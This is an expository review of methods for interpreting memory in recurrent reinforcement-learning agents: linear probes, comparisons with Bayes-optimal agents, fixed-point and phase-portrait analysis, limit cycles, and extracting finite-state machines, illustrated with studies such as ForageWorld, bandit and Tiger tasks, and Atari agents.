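How well a linear probe works can depend on which quantity it is trained to predict. Suppose an agent hears reports about whether a treasure is on the left or right, and each report is correct 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each "left" report multiplies the odds of left by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "right" report divides them by 4. The log odds therefore rise or fall by 1.39 each time, so a single unit can represent the belief exactly by keeping a running total. Starting from even odds, three "left" reports bring the total to 4.16, which corresponds to a probability of 98.5%. A linear probe on this unit would recover the log odds perfectly but the probability only roughly, because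 the probability levels off near 0 and 1.

In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues construct a linear memory that reproduces beliefs in this logarithmic form whenever the hidden situation changes deterministically. An investigator who fails to decode probabilities should therefore try decoding their logarithms. A nonlinear probe is another option, but Belinkov reports that these tend to have low selectivity, so the shuffled-label control is even more important for them.

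Even with all these controls, a high score leaves open whether the agent uses the information, which an investigator can test only by intervening.

### ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler and colleagues built ForageWorld to study memory in a setting that resembles animal foraging. The world is a 96 × 96 grid, and the agent sees a 9 × 11 area around itself. Food comes from cows in scattered patches, which run low as the agent eats, and water comes only from lakes. Predators chase the agent when they have a line of sight to it, and it cannot move while it sleeps. At each step, the agent earns 0.5 if its health, food, water and energy are all above half their maximum, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. When it dies, it restarts in a new, randomly generated arena.

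The agent has a single recurrent layer of 512 GRU units and about 6.5 million weights in total. Training took 3 billion steps, or one to two days on one GPU. The researchers gave the network an extra output that predicts the agent's position relative to its starting point, and trained this output together with the policy. The network was therefore trained explicitly to track position as well as to earn reward.

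Trained agents first explored in widening loops around the starting point, then moved more directly between the food patches they had found. Agents without recurrence got stuck in small loops and died much sooner, so memory helps in this task.

To find out what guided the agents' returns to old patches, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 choices by five agents. The agents favored patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a later account with the same title, conclude that the agent tracks such variables over hundreds or thousands of steps. But the model did not include distance, and recently visited patches are often close. The decoders also predicted position, not cow counts or visit times, so the evidence that the agents remember those two variables comes only from behavior.

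The researchers decoded position with linear probes fitted by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They trained a separate probe for each interval into the past or future. Each probe was trained on the first 75% of every episode and scored on the last 25%. This split keeps most neighboring steps in the same set, but it is a weaker test than holding out whole episodes because both sets come from the same arenas.

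The probes could estimate the agent's position relative to its starting point up to 50–100 steps into the past and future, more accurately than a baseline computed from the agent's average movement. They also became more accurate during training. The 2026 account calls the probes' ability to predict future positions a strong indicator of planning.

A simpler explanation is that the agent's current position already gives a fair idea of where it was 50 steps ago and where it will be 50 steps later, because it can cover only a limited distance in that time and slept about a quarter of the time. A stricter baseline would be a probe that receives the agent's true position and latest movement. If the hidden state predicted future positions no better than this baseline, it might contain a position but no plan. The study also found that positions relative to the agent could not be decoded above chance,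 which fits the simpler explanation. If these include the agent's future position relative to its current one, the decoding of future positions may depend entirely on the current position.

The researchers also changed the network and the training, with five seeds for each variant.

| Variant | Performance | Decoding of position |
|---|---|---|
| No recurrence | Much worse | Not applicable |
| 64 units, about 550,000 weights | Worse | Not given |
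| 128 units, pruned | Worse | Not given |
| 512 units, 90% of weights pruned | About the same | Moderately better |
| 512 units, no position prediction | Worse in large arenas, unchanged in small ones | At chance |

Pruning, which here means removing the smallest weights during training, made the large network easier to interpret without reducing its reward. The probes for past and future positions relied on more clearly separate groups of units. The smaller network did not have enough spare capacity for this. An investigator who wants a simple network may therefore do better to train a large one and prune it than to start with a small one.

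A network trained on reward alone, without the position output, did not store the agent's position in a form that a linear probe could read. The decoded map of the arena therefore came largely from training the network to output position. Agents without this training still moved in similar patterns, so they either navigated in some other way or stored position in a form that the probes missed.

*SkyNet* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents for a card game. In the baseline agent, probes for the total value of the hidden cards had negative R². Only one representation, from an agent trained with extra outputs, gave positive R² for both hidden-card quantities, and those values were modest.

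### A task with a known ideal memory

Mathematicians know exactly what an ideal agent would remember in a bandit task, but nobody knows this for ForageWorld. In a bandit task, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, like the levers of two slot machines. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own probability, which stays fixed within an episode and changes between episodes. The agent does not know these probabilities.

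Suppose that every payout probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. After s rewards and f failures on an arm, Bayes' rule gives an average estimate of

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

Three rewards and one failure give an estimated payout probability of 4/6, or about 0.67. The order makes no difference because every sequence with three rewards and one failure has the same probability, p³(1 − p), where p is the true payout probability. An ideal agent can therefore keep only the counts. After twenty pulls of two arms, there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories but only 1,771 combinations of counts.

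An ideal memory needs to hold more than the average. One reward and no failures also gives 2/3, but if the next pull fails, the estimate drops to 1/2 after this shorter history and to 4/7 after the longer one. The memory should therefore keep these two cases apart, while treating histories with equal counts as equivalent. A probe that decoded only the average could score perfectly without testing either requirement.

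### Comparing an agent with the ideal one

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested both requirements with a method from theoretical computer science. A recurrent agent with fixed weights is a state machine: given its current state and an input, it produces an output and a new state. Machine M simulates machine N if a function φ can translate every state of N into a state of M so that

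- when both machines receive the same input, the translated states continue to match, and
- the outputs computed from matching states are the same.

If each machine can simulate the other, the two are computationally equivalent. The internal numbers may look completely different.

Trained networks match the ideal agent only approximately, so Mikulik and colleagues trained a small neural network to serve as φ and measured two kinds of error. State dissimilarity is the mean squared difference between the translated states and the states the other machine reached. Output dissimilarity measures how much the output changes when the machine computes it from the translated state. In bandit tasks it compares rewards, because several policies can be equally good. Both machines must process the same history, so the researchers fed the network's actions and rewards to the ideal agent.

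In one study, LSTM-based meta-reinforcement-learning agents were trained on four bandit tasks and similar networks on ten prediction tasks, with ten runs per task and episodes of 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. Translating network states into ideal states also worked well, with low output dissimilarity, but translating ideal states into network states sometimes produced substantial output dissimilarity.

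Mikulik and colleagues suggest that the networks stored more information than they needed. For example, an ideal agent that predicts coin flips reaches the same state after heads–tails–heads as after tails–heads–heads. If a network reaches two different states, φ can map both to the ideal state, but it cannot map that one state back to two. Training rewards good predictions and does nothing to remove the order of the flips from the network's state.

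The experiment also showed a weakness of state dissimilarity, because untrained networks often scored about as well on it as trained ones in the bandit tasks. A large random recurrent network tends to map each history to a different state, and a flexible φ can then learn which state corresponds to which counts. The untrained control addresses the same problem for probes, and this problem is why the method needs the output comparison and both directions.

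### Training an agent to predict

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), Kuo, Dabney and colleagues asked whether a different training target would produce a more compact memory. In their predictive agent, a recurrent network feeds a narrow bottleneck layer, which is the policy's only input. The recurrent network learns by predicting the next observation and reward, and only the policy is trained to earn reward. They compared this agent with one that had the same layout but was trained entirely to earn reward.

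They used six classes of task with known ideal solutions. One was Tiger, in which the agent must open one of two doors. Opening the door with the treasure gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and a noisy clue about which door is which. If the clue is right 80% of the time, opening the door it favors has an expected reward of −12 after one clue, but about +3.5 after two matching clues. The agent therefore needs to track how certain it is, as well as which door is more likely to hide the treasure.

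In most tasks, both agents earned close to the ideal reward. Translating the ideal state into either agent's recurrent layer gave a poor match, as Mikulik and colleagues had found, but translating it into the predictive agent's bottleneck gave a much closer one. The reward-trained agent's bottleneck was the same size but matched less well, so narrowness alone can't explain the result. The compact belief appeared in the layer that feeds the policy, while the recurrent layer still carried extra detail. An investigator's conclusion about the agent would therefore depend on which layer they recorded.

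The reward-trained agent failed on two of the harder tasks. One was a version of Tiger with a moving tiger and unreliable clues. The other was a bandit with ten ordinary arms and an eleventh that gave little reward but revealed which arm was best. The agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not consistently use the information it gained.

Kuo and colleagues also trained agents on a moving tiger with 70% accurate clues and tested them with 80% accurate ones. The predictive agent scored about −15.9 and the reward-trained agent −25.6. The researchers attribute the predictive agent's advantage to its better memory. That is plausible, but predictive training changed both the memory and the way the agent learned, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

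### Evidence for belief states

These results support a common view that a recurrent agent's hidden state represents a belief about its situation. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) point out in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* that forming beliefs is only one way to handle partial observability.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested the account through behavior. They compared an ordinary meta-reinforcement-learning agent with one whose hidden state they cleared between episodes. After the first episode, they gave the second agent the task's identity as an input instead. In a bandit where one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0, both agents averaged a total reward of 9.5 over ten pulls, the expected total for guessing once and then always choosing correctly.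 In a corridor with a goal at one end, both searched in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second.

Alver and Precup conclude that the hidden state acts as a belief about the current task. Their result shows that the memory only has to carry the task's identity between episodes, but not what else the hidden state contains or whether it represents probabilities. In the bandit, one pull is enough to identify the task with certainty, so the belief amounts to a single bit.

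In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) calculated the correct belief at each step and estimated its mutual information with the hidden state, throughout training, for five kinds of recurrent network. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing either the belief or the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the other.

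Bakker's maze with a corridor of length 50 has 51 positions and two possible cues, so the maximum mutual information is log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Across networks and training, the correlation between mutual information and reward was 0.82, compared with 0.53 in a corridor of length 100.

Most of those bits concern position, however, and only one concerns the cue. A network that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the cue would reach 5.67 bits and still have to guess at the junction. To learn what the agent remembers about the cue, an investigator should measure that part of the belief separately.

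The networks probably tracked position because Lambrechts and colleagues trained them to predict future reward, discounted by 2% per step, so the correct prediction depends on the remaining distance. An agent doesn't need to track its position to reach the junction, since it can walk until it sees it. Lambrechts and colleagues note that such predictions generally require a richer memory than the best policy does. The training method, as well as the task, can therefore affect what an investigator decodes.

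The most informative experiment gave the agent noisy observations of extra variables that wandered at random and had no effect on reward. During training, the hidden state's mutual information with the relevant part of the belief rose, while that with the irrelevant part fell. Both kept changing long after the agent had found the best policy. With four irrelevant variables, though, the hidden state still contained more bits about them than about the maze. The evidence favors a weaker version of the belief account, in which training strengthens the parts of the belief that affect reward, over a strict version that would require the network to keep the full distribution.

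### Hidden states as value gradients

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) go further in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, arguing that the agent needs only the part of the belief on which its best action depends. For tasks with continuous states, such as controlling a robot, they identify this part as the value gradient, also called the co-state. It measures how much a small change in each part of the true state would change the total future cost. The idea comes from Pontryagin's minimum principle, a theorem of control theory.

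In the simplest case, the agent applies a force u at a cost of ½ru², and each unit of force changes the state at rate g. If λ is the value gradient, the best force is

u = −gλ / r.

An agent that knows g and r can calculate this from λ without knowing the state itself.

A linear probe cannot always distinguish the two accounts. If the physics is linear and the costs are quadratic, the value gradient is a fixed matrix times the estimated state. When that matrix is invertible, linear probes can decode both quantities if they can decode either. Leeftink and colleagues therefore used a nonlinear task, in which the agent observes part of a simulated nerve cell's state and must bring the cell's oscillating voltage to rest.

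They calculated 500 optimal trajectories and fitted a linear model from the true state to the value gradient, which gave an R² of 0.870. If a hidden state only tracked the true state linearly, a probe should not decode the value gradient better than this ceiling. They then trained six kinds of network, with ten seeds each, and recalculated the ceiling for the states that each policy visited. They also trained versions with an extra target that pushed the hidden state towards an estimate of the value gradient.

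| Network | R², reward only | Difference from ceiling | R², extra target | Difference from ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.915 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.920 | +0.060 |
| LRU | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.867 | +0.033 |
| S6 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

The last four networks update their hidden state by a linear rule whose coefficients do not depend on the hidden state. The value gradient follows a rule of the same form, so in principle these networks are well suited to encoding it. But when trained on reward alone, only S6 scored clearly above the ceiling. With the extra target, the GRU scored highest, even though its update rule has a different form. As in ForageWorld, the training target mattered more than the type of network. The extra target also improved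 reward on two simulated humanoid robots, so it is useful for training, but most networks did not learn this representation without it.

Even a score above the ceiling is not conclusive, because the value gradient is itself a function of the true state. If a network stored both the voltage and its cube, a linear probe could use them to beat the ceiling even if the network did not represent value at all. A better control would be to decode other nonlinear functions of the state that are equally hard to obtain from it linearly. If the probe decoded the value gradient much better than these functions, there would be stronger evidence that the gradient has a special role.

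A more direct test would be to train agents on the same physics and sensors but with different goals, chosen so that the same variables remain relevant. The correct belief after a given history would stay the same, but the value gradient would change. If the hidden states encoded value gradients, they should differ between agents in line with the change in goals. Hidden states also vary randomly between seeds, so each goal would need several agents.

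Leeftink and colleagues describe the two accounts as nested, since the value gradient is calculated from the belief. In the bandit, an agent may need to keep more of the belief than its next action requires. On the last pull, only each arm's expected payout matters, so one reward without a failure is as good as three rewards with one failure. On any earlier pull, an agent that had merged the two histories could not update its estimate correctly after the next result. An investigator could compare the hidden states for these histories at different points in the episode. If they differed early on and merged before the last pull, the agent would be keeping only the information it still needed. If they stayed apart, the result would fit either a full belief or a network that training had not pushed to discard the difference.

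## Mapping how the memory changes from step to step

Probing the hidden state at one moment can show that an agent remembers a cue, but not what keeps the memory from fading or what would erase it. To find out, an investigator can treat the trained network as a dynamical system, which is a state and a rule that gives the next state. The hidden state is a point in a space with one dimension for each number the network carries forward, and each observation moves the point.

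### A memory with one unit

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions and its whole memory is one number, L, the log odds that it will choose the first action. The network replaces L with 0.8L + 1 after a reward for the first action, and with 0.8L after an unrewarded choice.

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. For rewarded choices, L = 0.8L + 1, so 0.2L = 1 and L = 5. For unrewarded choices, L = 0.8L, so L = 0. The table shows the change in L from three starting points.

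| L | Probability of first action | Change after a reward for the first action | Change after no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | +2 | +1 |
| 0 | 50% | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0 | −1 |

Repeated rewards make the agent choose the first action almost every time. Repeated failures make it indifferent but never make it prefer the second action. A reward has the largest effect when the agent was least likely to choose the first action. If the agent starts out indifferent, five rewards in a row bring L to 3.36, which is a 96.6% probability of choosing the first action.

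Both fixed points are attractors, meaning nearby states move towards them. Each update multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 0.8. A fixed point of a one-number memory is stable if the slope of the update there is between −1 and 1. With a slope of 1.1, L would move away from the fixed point, and with a slope of −0.5 it would jump from side to side while approaching it.

If the factor were exactly 1, an unrewarded choice would leave every value of L unchanged, so every value would be a fixed point. In a network with several units, such points can form a line attractor, which is a line that attracts the states around it. A line attractor can store a continuous quantity, such as a running total of evidence. Disturbances away from the line die out, but those along it remain as errors. The corridor agent needs only two separate attractors, one for each cue, and these would correct any small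 disturbance.

A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that the system goes round repeatedly and that attracts nearby states.

### Finding fixed points in larger networks

With hundreds of units, nobody can solve for the fixed points by hand. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which Sussillo and Barak introduced. The investigator holds the observation x constant and searches for hidden states h that minimize

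q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²,

where F is the network's update. At a fixed point, q is zero. The search normally starts from many recorded hidden states, because each start may lead to a different fixed point. The investigator then computes the Jacobian, a table of how much each unit's next value changes when each current value changes slightly. Its eigenvalues play the same role as the slope in the one-unit example. If all of them have a magnitude below 1, the point is an attractor. One eigenvalue close to 1, with the rest well below it, suggests a line attractor.

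An agent's observations rarely stay constant, and each new one can move the fixed point. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studied this in a recurrent image classifier whose effective input changes at every step. The state followed the moving fixed point about one step behind and never settled. An investigator who searched such a recording only for points where the state stopped changing would find none, even though fixed points explain the movement well.

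A network can also remember correctly without an attractor. *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks* (2026) found that networks tested over short periods usually produced the right output from a brief burst of activity that soon decayed. The investigator could check whether the corridor agent does the same by extending the corridor far beyond the lengths used in training. A slowly fading memory should eventually fail, while one held by an attractor should survive.

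The method of training may influence the result too. Maheswaranathan found that different networks share a pattern of fixed points, but those networks were trained on correct answers, and the finding may not hold for agents trained with reinforcement learning. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) compared the two kinds of training on a decision task. Reinforcement learning produced oscillating solutions, particularly when the evidence was ambiguous, while training on correct answers mostly produced stable fixed points. This is a reason to look for cycles as well as fixed points in an agent.

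### Tiny networks fitted to choices

Maps of this kind are easiest to read when the network has very few units. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used GRUs that often had only one to four units. They trained most of these networks to predict the choices of individual monkeys, rats, mice and people, so those maps describe the subjects' behavior rather than a strategy the network learned from reward.

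The study covered eight datasets from six tasks. In the reversal task, one of two actions is rewarded more often, and the better action changes without warning. In the two-stage task, each action usually leads to one of two places but sometimes to the other, and each place has its own changing probability of giving a reward. In a third task, the place each action usually leads to also changes. The other three were more complex tasks for people. On each trial, the network received the previous action, place and reward, and gave a probability for each possible next action.

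Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 classical models on the animal tasks. Classical models update a few quantities with hand-written equations. For instance, a model might store an estimated value for each action and move it part of the way towards the latest reward. A network with a given number of units predicted choices better than every classical model that carried the same number of quantities from trial to trial. Two units were enough for the reversal and two-stage tasks, and four gave the best predictions on the third animal task.

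The networks were more flexible than the classical models. Those with one or two units had 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while a typical classical model had 2 to 10. Extra parameters can fit noise, but the researchers scored every model on trials not used to fit it. They also simulated subjects that followed known classical rules. On those data, the tiny networks matched the true model but did not beat it, as expected if they were fitting the rule rather than the noise.

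A network needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from one subject before it predicted choices better than the classical models, and people usually complete far fewer. The researchers therefore trained a larger network on many subjects, then trained a tiny one to reproduce the larger network's probabilities for a single subject. For one representative mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. With the same technique, networks of 5 to 20 units gave the best predictions of human choices.

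### Reading the maps

For a one-unit network, Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in L against L itself, with a separate curve for each combination of action and reward. This kind of plot is called a phase portrait, and the table for the invented unit contains six points from such a plot. A curve has a fixed point where it crosses zero, and the point is an attractor if the curve slopes gently downwards there.

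Classical learning rules have recognizable phase portraits. A simple value-learning rule has three attractors: a strong preference for each of the two actions after repeated rewards, and indifference after repeated failures. The invented unit follows this pattern if a reward for the second action changes L to 0.8L − 1. A Bayesian rule for the reversal task has only two attractors, because a failure of one action counts as evidence for the other.

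The portrait for one monkey mostly resembled value learning. Unrewarded trials moved the preference towards zero, and surprising rewards changed it a lot. But some of the curves bent where the classical rule would give straight lines, so the monkey's learning rate depended on its current preference. None of the classical models in the comparison included this dependence.

With two units, the portrait becomes a vector field, a plane with an arrow at each point showing the next movement. In a two-unit network fitted to the monkey's choices, the value of the chosen action unexpectedly moved towards the value of the other action after an unrewarded trial, rather than towards zero. For example, if the values are 0.8 and 0.4 and the rule closes half the gap, an unrewarded choice of the first action changes them to 0.6 and 0.4. Every state with equal values is then a fixed point, so these states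 form a line attractor.

Ji-An and colleagues tested this interpretation by adding the rule to a classical model. The new model predicted the monkey's choices better than models in which values decay to zero, and nearly as well as the two-unit network. This test is useful for checking any interpretation of a map, because a rule based on misread arrows will probably predict badly.

With three or more units, a flat plot can no longer show the whole vector field. For these networks, the researchers used dynamical regression, which approximates the change in each action's preference by a weighted sum of all current preferences:

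ΔPᵢ ≈ β₀ + β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + … + β_dP_d.

They fitted separate weights for each type of outcome. For the invented unit after a reward, the regression would give β₀ = 1 and a weight of −0.2 on L, which describes the rule exactly. In the monkey's network, a positive weight on the other action's preference confirmed the drift towards it. But the regression is linear, so it would miss the bends in the one-unit portrait.

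Limiting the number of units is one way to get a readable map. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, instead gave each of five memory variables its own small update network and penalized the whole model for carrying information forward. They tested the method on choices generated by an artificial learner that kept one value per action. The trained network carried information in only two of its five variables, and each changed only after its corresponding action was chosen, as in the learner. The method also recovered the different update rules of a second artificial learner. The test on the first learner used 1,000 sessions of 500 trials, far more data than most experiments provide.

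A map can mislead if its axes leave out part of the memory. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues modelled 862 people choosing between four actions with drifting rewards. The best classical model predicted 60.6% of choices by people it had not been fitted to. Replacing its equations with flexible networks, while keeping the same memory variables, raised this only to 60.8%. A model with separate, richer memory reached 68.3%, the same as an unrestricted recurrent network. In that model, the same reward could have very different effects depending on earlier rewards, sometimes from dozens of trials before. A map with only the current values on its axes would show those effects as unexplained scatter.

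### An agent trained on the two-stage task

Ji-An and colleagues also applied their maps to meta-reinforcement-learning agents, which they trained on the two-stage task using five random seeds. Each agent was an LSTM with 48 units. In the task, each action led to its usual place 80% of the time. One place gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and on each trial there was a 2.5% chance that these reward probabilities would swap.

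An oracle that always knew the better place would earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 rewards per trial, and random choice would earn 0.5. The agents averaged 0.64.

Earlier researchers had concluded from such agents' behavior and prediction errors that the agents used model-based reinforcement learning. A model-based learner estimates the value of each place and chooses between actions based on its knowledge of where they lead. Suppose the first action leads, unusually, to the second place and brings a reward. A learner that ignored the places would repeat the first action, but a model-based learner would be more likely to switch to the second action, because that action usually leads to the second place.

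But a Bayesian learner, which tracks the probability that each place is currently the better one, would switch too. The two learners differ in how much each result changes their preferences. With these payout probabilities, a reward at the first place multiplies the odds that it is the better place by 4, and a failure divides them by 4, the same factor as for each treasure report in the earlier example. The learner then allows for the 2.5% chance of a change. After repeated rewards, its belief that the first place is better levels off at about 96.7%. A single failure then lowers that belief to 86.1%, a drop of about 11 percentage points. If the belief starts at 50%, the same failure lowers it to 21.5%, a drop of 28.5 points.

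The model-based learner in this comparison moves its value estimate by a constant fraction of the surprise, so a failure changes its preference most when the learner was most confident, as with the invented unit. Plotting the change in preference against the preference itself distinguishes the two learners, even though both switch after the same rare event.

Ji-An and colleagues found that the trained agent's portrait resembled that of a Bayesian learner with one variable, but not those of the model-based learners. It also differed from the portraits of animals on the same task. Before training converged, the agent's representations did not match any of the known models.

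The match with the Bayesian learner was close but not exact. A Bayesian learner's next preference depends only on its current preference and the latest result. The trained agent's portrait contained several parallel curves, which means that the same preference and result could lead to slightly different changes depending on earlier events. Its hidden state therefore carried extra information about the history, as Mikulik and colleagues had found in their bandit agents, and some of this information affected the agent's choices.

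The comparison needed only the agent's action probabilities, which a researcher studying a mouse would have to estimate by fitting a model. However, the portrait reduces 48 units to one number, so it shows the rule the agent follows but not how the units carry it out. An investigator could learn more by plotting the full hidden states and finding the direction that separates the parallel curves.

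### Cycles in agents that repeat an episode

In the two-stage task, the better place keeps changing, so the agent must keep adapting. Li and colleagues studied agents that could finish adapting because they solved the same maze or game level several times in a row. After each success, the environment reset to its starting position, but the agent kept its hidden state and could use what it had learned.

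The mazes were 10 × 10 grids in which the agent saw only the 3 × 3 area around itself. The video games came from Procgen, a collection with randomly generated levels. The researchers used three kinds of recurrent network: plain networks, GRUs and Mamba, a newer design with a different form of recurrent memory. They trained some with an ordinary reinforcement learning method and others with evolution strategies, which try many small random changes to the weights and favor those that score well.

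Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state traced a closed loop, returning almost exactly to the same point after each episode. This happened with every network type and both training methods. When the researchers added random noise to the hidden state partway through an episode, the state soon returned to the loop in most environments. Recovery took much longer in the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where the agent must keep reacting to moving enemies or fish.

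To measure this stability, Li and colleagues ran pairs of episodes that began with a tiny difference and recorded the distance δ between them at each step. They averaged its growth over K steps with the finite-time Lyapunov indicator:

FTLI(t, K) = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ log[δ(t+k+1) / δ(t+k)], summed from k = 0 to K − 1.

Neighboring terms cancel in the sum, which leaves log[δ(t+K)/δ(t)] divided by K − 1. The result is negative if the two runs came together and positive if they moved apart. Two copies of the invented unit that received the same rewards would have a value of about log 0.8 = −0.22. The trained agents had mostly negative values, and untrained networks had positive ones.

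The researchers used K = 1,000, which can be too long when runs converge quickly. Two copies of the invented unit that started one apart would be identical to within double-precision rounding after about 160 steps, and the logarithm of a zero difference is undefined. Using a shorter horizon or enlarging the difference again at regular intervals avoids this.

A negative value shows contraction, but not that there is a cycle. For example, the invented unit has a negative value and settles at 5 if the rewards continue. The evidence for cycles is the closed loops.

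### How much of the cycle comes from the repetition

The agents received nearly the same sequence of observations in every episode, which would make many kinds of memory cycle. Suppose the invented unit receives a reward and a failure in strict alternation. A reward followed by a failure turns L into 0.8(0.8L + 1) = 0.64L + 0.8, which has a fixed point at 2.22. From any starting value, L ends up alternating between 2.22 and 2.78. This cycle is stable even though the unit isn't specially suited to cycling.

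Li and colleagues prove that if a network always brings neighboring states closer together and its input repeats every T steps, its state converges to a single cycle of length T. The repeated episodes can therefore explain the rhythm. Training produced this contraction, since untrained networks amplified small differences.

The agent also has to choose actions that produce the same observations again. To test this, Li and colleagues started copies of a trained network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed each copy a recorded sequence of observations. Many copies settled into stable cycles but chose actions that would not have kept the sequence going if they had controlled the agent. The researchers call these cycles "ghost orbits". Only a small set of cycles produced the right action at every step. Because the same input led to several cycles, the contraction must hold only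 within separate regions of the space. A network that contracted everywhere would have just one cycle for that input.

They found no self-sustaining cycles in random networks and concluded that the cycles are learned. This comparison is weak because the random networks did not contract. A better control would be an untrained network with its recurrent weights scaled down until it does contract. If that network also formed loops when it received the agent's observations, the loops alone would be little evidence of learning.

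The same control would also help test the study's finding that similar routes had similar cycles. In mazes, the distances between routes correlated at 0.95 with the distances between their cycles for one type of agent. In the game Jumper, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.75. But similar routes also produce similar observations, and a contracting network may turn similar inputs into similar cycles without having learned anything about routes. The study's own control cannot rule out this explanation because it used random hidden states, adjusted to give the right actions, that did not come from the observations.

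There is better evidence that the hidden state on the loop contains something useful. An agent that started a run with this state typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250.

Holding the observation constant would help determine where the rhythm comes from. A contracting network should then settle at a fixed point, so any loop that continued would have to come from the network itself. Li and colleagues say their results apply to repeated episodes, and that agents in continuing tasks may instead have fixed points or chaotic movement.

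### Turning a network into a finite-state machine

If a network's memory stays near a few separate attractors, an investigator may be able to replace the map with a short list of states. A Moore machine consists of such a list, an action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and observation. The corridor agent needs a starting state and four others: walking after a left cue, walking after a right cue, turning left, and turning right.

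*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) introduced a way to extract a finite-state machine from a trained agent.

1. Record the hidden states and the features that the network computes from each observation.
2. Train two small networks to compress these recordings into codes whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the originals from the codes.
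3. Insert the two networks into the agent, so that its memory and observations must pass through the codes. If the agent's behavior changes, train the combined network to reproduce the original action probabilities.
4. Run the agent again and list every code that occurs and every transition between codes.
5. Merge states that are equivalent, meaning that they lead to the same actions for every sequence of observations.

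A code with 64 entries has 3⁶⁴ possible values, but an agent may use only a few hundred of them.

The method was first tested on networks whose correct machine was already known. In one set of tasks with codes of different sizes, it recovered the correct machine in 11 of 12 cases. The remaining machine had 50 states where 10 would have been enough, and it was right 98% of the time. For a network trained to recognize strings of zeros and ones, using 8 code entries produced a machine with 115 states and 96% accuracy, while using 16 produced the correct 4 states and no errors. A surprisingly large machine can therefore mean that the codes lost information rather than that the agent's strategy is complicated.

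They then applied the method to agents for six Atari video games, with four combinations of code sizes for each.

| Game | Agent's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
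| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The Pong machine used no memory, because each observation led to the same state regardless of what came before. The Bowling machine instead ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of actions. This was possible because the researchers used versions of the games without randomness.

In Breakout, the machine lost about half the score because it never pressed the button needed to continue after clearing the first board. The recordings contained few examples of this moment, and the codes reconstructed it badly.

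### When the machine is a faithful description

Merging a machine's states preserves its actions but can make the machine harder to understand. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that single states in the merged Pong and Bowling machines covered game situations that looked completely different to a person. They therefore kept the large machine and simplified only its diagram, for example by drawing a long sequence without branches as one arrow. This left the decision points, where the next state depended on the observation.

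In one Pong agent, this reduced hundreds of states to a single decision point with three branches. The agent chose a branch based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. When Danesh and colleagues removed two of the branches, the score stayed at 21. They repeated the procedure for agents in seven Atari games without randomness and could remove every decision point without lowering the score.

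These agents did use their observations, since a different image sent them down a different branch, but they didn't need to. The pruned machine shows what would have been enough to earn the score, but it no longer describes the original agent. An investigator who wants to know what the agent actually does should keep the branches.

On two simple control tasks with random starts, the machines kept two decision points that made sense. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, these depended mainly on the pole's speed and angle. Lunar Lander's two machines were much harder to reduce and still had 184 and 230 decision points after pruning. Merging states produced much smaller machines but lowered the score, in one case from 204.9 to 147. This is probably because the table contains only transitions that occurred in the recordings, so merging can fill in missing transitions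 with guesses, and new episodes then reach some of them.

In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes mostly passed through different states, so the machine kept growing. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either their method was inadequate or the agents had learned many separate action sequences and followed whichever fitted best.

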